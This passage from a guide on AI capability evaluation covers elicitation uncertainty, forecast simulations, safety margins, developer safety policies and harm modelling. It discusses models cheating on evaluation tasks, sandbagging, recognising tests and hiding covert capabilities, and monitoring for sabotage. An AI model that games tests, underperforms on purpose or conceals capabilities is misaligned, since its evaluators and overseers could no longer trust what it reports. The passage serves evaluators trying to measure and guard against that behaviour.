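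Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have done some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success overestimates the model if there are some it couldn't have done. Leaving the runs out is accurate only if the model would have done about as well on them as on similar runs in which it didn't cheat. A better solution is to fix the bugs and rerun the tasks. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

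METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That is a reasonable way to judge the model, but a forecaster can't then use the conclusion as new evidence for the trend.

Cheating can also change the slope of the measured trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. If newer models cheat more often and evaluators keep counting it as failure, measured progress will slow even if capability keeps growing at the same rate.

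### Simulating the forecast

A simulation can combine these uncertainties in a single forecast:

1. Choose the threshold, the actor and the scoring rule.
2. Draw a random sample of the test tasks, with repeats allowed, and recalculate every past model's horizon from it. Using the same sample for all models preserves the errors they share.
3. Draw an amplification factor for each model from the distribution estimated earlier, and multiply its horizon by that factor. Factors for similar models should usually be correlated. If token caps differed between models, adjust for that too.
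4. Fit a trend to the adjusted horizons, and draw a slope and level from the range that the fit allows.
5. Extend the trend to the threshold, add a random deviation for the luck of individual training runs, and record the date.
6. Repeat this 10,000 times. Report the median date, the 90% interval and the chance of reaching the threshold before any date that matters for a decision.

In a simplified example, the measured horizon has risen from 3.75 minutes to 4 hours in two years, doubling every four months. Each measurement has a 90% interval from half to twice its value. Elicitation multiplies horizons by a median of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.2 to 4. The threshold is 40 hours. The example uses only two past models and leaves out deviations from the trend.

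| What the forecast includes | Median months to threshold | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error only | 13 | 8 to 22 |
| Measurement error and one constant factor | 9 | 3 to 17 |
| Measurement error and a separate factor for each model | 9 | 3 to 19 |

The chance of reaching the threshold within six months is about 1% in the first row and 25% in the last, so someone who ignored elicitation would see almost no need to prepare for it.

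The level and slope must come from the same random draws, because if the newest model's elicited horizon is higher than expected, the trend both starts closer to the threshold and rises faster. Drawing them separately misses this connection and makes the last interval too narrow, at 3 to 16 months.

The evaluator can also fix one source of error at a time to see which is worth reducing. Learning that the newest model's factor is exactly 2.2 would narrow the last interval to 4 to 16 months. Learning instead that its measured horizon of 4 hours is exact would narrow the interval to about 5 to 15 months. Both more test tasks and a better measurement of the factor would therefore be useful.

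For a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator should run the whole simulation once under each scoring rule and report the results side by side. Averaging them would require a probability that each rule is right, and the test results don't provide one.

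## Setting a safety margin and checking an estimate

The model in the running example would succeed on about 6% of hacking tasks in a better scaffold, with a 90% interval of 1.5% to 20%. Suppose its developer had decided before testing to add safeguards, such as restricted access, if the success rate was above 10%. The interval includes that threshold, so the developer needs a rule for turning the estimate into a decision.

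### Three decision rules

| Rule | Add safeguards if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Median | the median is above 10% | The median is 6%, so no safeguards |
| Upper bound | the 95th percentile is above 10% | The 95th percentile is 20%, so add safeguards |
| Expected cost | leaving them out would cost more on average | Depends on the costs |

Acting on the median ignores the roughly 25% chance that the true rate is above 10%. Using the 95th percentile instead accounts for that chance but ignores the downsides of the safeguards.

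The expected-cost rule uses both. A miss means leaving out safeguards that the model needs, and a false alarm means adding safeguards that it doesn't need. If p is the chance that the success rate is above the threshold, the developer should add safeguards when

p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If p is 25%, safeguards are worthwhile when a miss costs more than three times as much as a false alarm. If a miss would cost $200 million and a false alarm $10 million, the expected cost is $50 million without safeguards and $7.5 million with them.

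The first two rules are special cases of the third. Acting on the median means adding safeguards when p is above 50%, which is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Acting on the 95th percentile means adding them when p is above 5%, which is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who chooses a percentile is therefore choosing, perhaps without noticing, how much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm.

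Knowing how much worse a miss is than a false alarm also helps when nobody can justify a distribution for the amplification factor. If a miss is 19 times as bad, people only have to agree on whether p is above or below 5%, which is easier than agreeing on its value.

These rules assume there is no harm below a 10% success rate and full harm from 10% up. If harm instead rises in proportion to the success rate, expected harm depends on the mean success rate. In the example, the mean is about 8%, which is higher than the median because the interval extends further above the median than below it.

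More testing can change the decision. In the earlier version of the example where the model also failed 50 tasks without hints, the chance of exceeding 10% fell to about 4%, so the upper-bound rule would let the developer leave out the safeguards. At AISI's average price of $10 a run, those 50 runs would cost about $500, which is worth paying because the result could reverse an expensive decision.

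### How large the margin has to be

Under the upper-bound rule, the median has to be at least 1.645 standard deviations below the threshold in log-odds. Expressed as a factor on the odds,

safety margin = e^(1.645 × standard deviation)

The estimate in the example has a standard deviation of 0.86, which gives a margin of about 4.1, so the median would have to be 2.6% or lower to satisfy the rule. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the margin would be 1.9 and a median of 5.4% would be low enough. A fixed margin would therefore be too small for imprecise estimates and larger than necessary for precise ones.

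The table shows how often each rule would lead the developer to add safeguards, if estimates vary around the true rate with a standard deviation of 0.86.

| True success rate | Median rule | Upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 37% |
| 5% | 19% | 78% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.5% |

The median rule would miss 17% of models that succeed 20% of the time. The upper-bound rule would almost never miss one, but it would raise a false alarm for 37% of models that succeed only 2% of the time. Halving the standard deviation would cut that false-alarm rate to about 1%, so a developer who finds the upper-bound rule too burdensome has a good reason to improve its measurements.

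The formula covers only the errors that the evaluator put into the interval. The evaluator can check past estimates to see whether the intervals have been wide enough. Suppose later elicitation exceeded 4 of the evaluator's 20 past upper bounds. If the bounds held 95% of the time, the chance of 4 or more failures would be less than 2%. If the bounds hold only 80% of the time, the evaluator's true standard deviations are nearly twice as large as the stated ones. In the example, this correction would raise the 95th percentile from 20% to about 50%.

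The 5% applies to each decision separately. A developer who clears 20 models or types of risk, each with a 5% chance of being above its threshold, has a 64% chance of wrongly clearing at least one if the errors are independent.

### What misses and false alarms cost

False alarms delay releases, deny useful help to legitimate researchers, and use compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the overhead of OpenAI's new token-level monitoring at roughly 20% of compute, which would be about $100 million on a $500 million training run. Frequent false alarms may also make people take later warnings less seriously.

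A missed capability does harm until the developer adds the safeguards. The developer can't add them once the weights are public, so the same 25% chance of a miss justifies much more caution before releasing the weights.

Developers can usually choose safeguards that fall between full protection and none. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes sandboxes for models during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. A developer can take a mildly disruptive precaution when the probability of a hidden capability is low, and a more disruptive one when the probability is higher. For example, limiting access for the two weeks it takes to run more tests is far less disruptive than limiting it permanently.

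The developer bears most of the losses from false alarms, while other people suffer most of the harm from missed capabilities. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore set its safety margin too low, which is a good argument for outside rules.

### What current rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter on safety and security. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show that they comply with the EU's AI Act in ways other than following the code, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026.

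Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's requirements on elicitation. Developers who sign the code must use methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The state of the art covers only existing methods, so the safety margin has to allow for later ones.

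According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code requires a developer to compare each systemic risk with predefined tiers before release and to quantify a safety margin that accounts for gaps in its evaluations. The developer must also run lighter evaluations throughout the model's life. It could calculate the safety margin with the formula above, provided that the formula's standard deviation includes the uncertainty about elicitation.

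Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, commits the company to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evidence about capabilities and its reasoning about the remaining risk. The policy does not specify a numerical margin or a minimum elicitation effort.

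Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were more specific. The first, from 2023, mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation, leaving a sixfold buffer for further scaling, and testing every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the first two with general requirements to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. Testing was now required after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. That version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A complete rewrite in February 2026 introduced the present system of Risk Reports.

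Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer on the grounds that the science of evaluations couldn't support a precise number. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low, but ten attempts can raise a 5% success rate to 40% for someone who can recognise a correct answer.

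Anthropic reasonably dropped a number it couldn't justify, but outsiders now have to judge an argument instead of checking whether the company met a numerical rule. The policy requires an external review only when a Risk Report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic's oversight trust can also request one.

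Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies tend to share the intention to evaluate models in a way that doesn't underestimate their full capabilities. But a reviewer can't tell from that intention how much effort a developer made or how much capability it may have missed.

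### Anthropic's uncertain findings

Three of Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how a developer handles a capability that it can't confidently rule out.

In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although its policy required a case about such risks only for models above the threshold. This makes sense under the expected-cost rule, because a report is a precaution that takes little effort. But a report doesn't make the model safer, so it can't replace stronger safeguards if the threshold is closer than Anthropic thought.

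Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses under-elicitation more directly. It claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. Its stated limitations include that models may have stronger covert capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. The report also relies on other claims, including that severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) is unlikely given Anthropic's alignment tests.

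Having several claims helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the claims about capability and alignment each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But a model that recognizes tests could both hide a covert capability and behave well in alignment tests. If that is the only way either claim can fail, the chance that both are wrong is 10%. A reviewer should therefore give the most weight to evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behavior in tests, such as evidence that monitoring would catch sabotage even by a model that is better at sabotage than Anthropic expects.

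In November, Anthropic appeared to reach two different conclusions about the threshold for AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic used the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, to place the model below the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. A day later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

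Zinner points out that both statements can be true, and the wording of the policy supports this. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI research to double the rate of progress, so a forecast can be enough. But someone who read only the system card could think Anthropic was still below the threshold. The finding about the model also matters because the rule on external review applies to models that cross the threshold. If Anthropic underestimated Mythos 5.2, it could wrongly conclude that it doesn't need a review, so an uncertain finding seems a good reason to get one anyway.

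### From capability to harm

A threshold of 10% on a set of hacking tasks is a stand-in for harm, and the same capability can do very different amounts of harm depending on who uses it and against whom. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to estimate the harm itself. They choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a company, and calculate

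annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate each quantity without AI, mostly from historical data, to work out how much harm AI adds. Then they ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts make separate estimates, discuss them and revise them. Each estimate consists of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within that range. A simulation then combines the estimates into a distribution of harm.

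The table applies a simplified version to the running example. Apart from the success rate on the test, the numbers are invented.

| Quantity | Central value | 90% interval | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 33 to 300 | 16% |
| Success rate on the test | 6% | 1.5% to 20% | 23% |
| Real success rate divided by test success rate | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 26% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $0.4 million to $10 million | 35% |

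Multiplying the central values gives 1.2 successful attacks and $2.4 million of damage a year. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for damage is about $0.16 million to $37 million. Knowing the model's test score exactly would narrow the interval only to about $0.22 million to $26 million. The mean is about $9 million, nearly four times the $2.4 million median, because a few very bad outcomes raise it. A decision based on expected cost should use the mean.

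Capability can also affect several of these quantities at once. Murray and colleagues ask experts to consider whether AI would attract more attackers, allow more attempts, and make each attempt more likely to succeed. In the example, going from the bottom to the top of the capability interval multiplies harm by about 13, or by about 180 if the number of attempts rises in proportion to the success rate. In that case, treating the rows of the table as independent would make the interval for harm much too narrow.

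Converting from test scores adds another difficulty. Murray and colleagues tell their experts to assume that the model solves the named task more than 9 times out of 10. A model with a 6% chance per attempt needs 38 independent attempts to have a better than 90% chance of at least one success, so whether it meets that assumption depends on the attacker's budget and ability to recognise success. Experts also need to know which elicitation gains the score already includes. If the evaluator has added the effect of a better scaffold and the experts then allow for attackers' better tools, the estimate counts the same gain twice.

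There is little evidence on how accurate such harm estimates are, because few recorded harms can be traced directly to AI. In one small check, the researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, including three they had secretly falsified. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot a bad number, at least in cybersecurity, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

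A harm estimate is more uncertain than a capability estimate, but it can be more useful because a developer can compare it with the cost of safeguards. It also shows which quantity to study next. In the example, finding out how test scores translate into real attacks would reduce the uncertainty more than testing the model further.

### When to test again

Because elicitation keeps improving, an estimate needs an expiry date. The evaluator can set one by working out when the upper bound will reach the threshold:

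months until expiry = (log-odds of threshold − log-odds of upper bound) / monthly growth in log-odds

Suppose the upper bound is 4% and the threshold is 10%. If better elicitation multiplies the odds by 1.5 every six months, the bound reaches the threshold in a little over 14 months, and the estimate expires. If the odds triple every six months, this takes about 5 months. When the rate is uncertain, the evaluator should use a fast but plausible one. For a forecast about future models, the expiry date should also leave enough time to build the safeguards.

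Some events should trigger a new test before that date:

- A new scaffold, tool or fine-tuning method beats the elicited score on similar tasks.
- Tokens become much cheaper, so that the specified actor can afford a larger budget.
- The developer gives the model new permissions or connects it to new systems.
- The model does something in use that it failed to do in testing.
- Someone finds a fault in the tasks or the scoring, or signs that the model was sandbagging.
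- The developer releases a more capable model, or begins to use one internally.

Anthropic's policy covers the last trigger by committing the company to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, the company has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

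More testing can quickly change a conclusion. OpenAI first judged that Astra might reach its critical level for hacking, the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. After further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on September 1, 2026 that the model did meet that level. A developer that had treated "might reach" as "has not reached" would have operated between the two assessments without the safeguards it turned out to need.

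### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can use the table below to check someone else's estimate, ideally starting with whichever problem could move the result across the threshold. The running example would need more work before anyone relied on it, because it has no test for sandbagging, no expiry date, and no experiment to support its factor for the better scaffold.

| Check | What the estimate should include | Symptom of failure |
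|---|---|---|
| Actor and budget | Who would use the model, with what access, tools, tokens and number of attempts | A single success rate for "malicious users", with no token limit |
| Held-out tasks | Final scores on tasks that nobody used to develop the scaffold or prompt | A development score far above the test score, or the best of many scaffolds with no fresh test |
| Source of each factor | The experiment, the models and tasks in it, and the unit of the factor | A round number such as "5 to 20 times" applied directly to the odds of success |
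| Evidence of transfer | Results from several models on similar tasks, with the variation between models included | An interval for the new model as narrow as the one for the model that supplied the factor |
| Zero successes | The number of independent runs, an upper bound, and any assumptions about milestones | A success rate of "0% ± 0%", or a failure caused by the same broken tool in every run |
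| Sandbagging | Fine-tuning on the tested tasks, and proof that the same method recovers a planted capability | Scores that stay the same with every amplifier, or a check that only removes refusals |
| Variance shares | How much each quantity contributes to the uncertainty, and how the result changes under other scoring rules | Thousands of extra runs with hints when most of the uncertainty is about the effect of the hints |
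| Expiry date | A date, the assumed rate of improvement, and events that require an earlier test | A current safety claim that relies on an undated test with an old scaffold |
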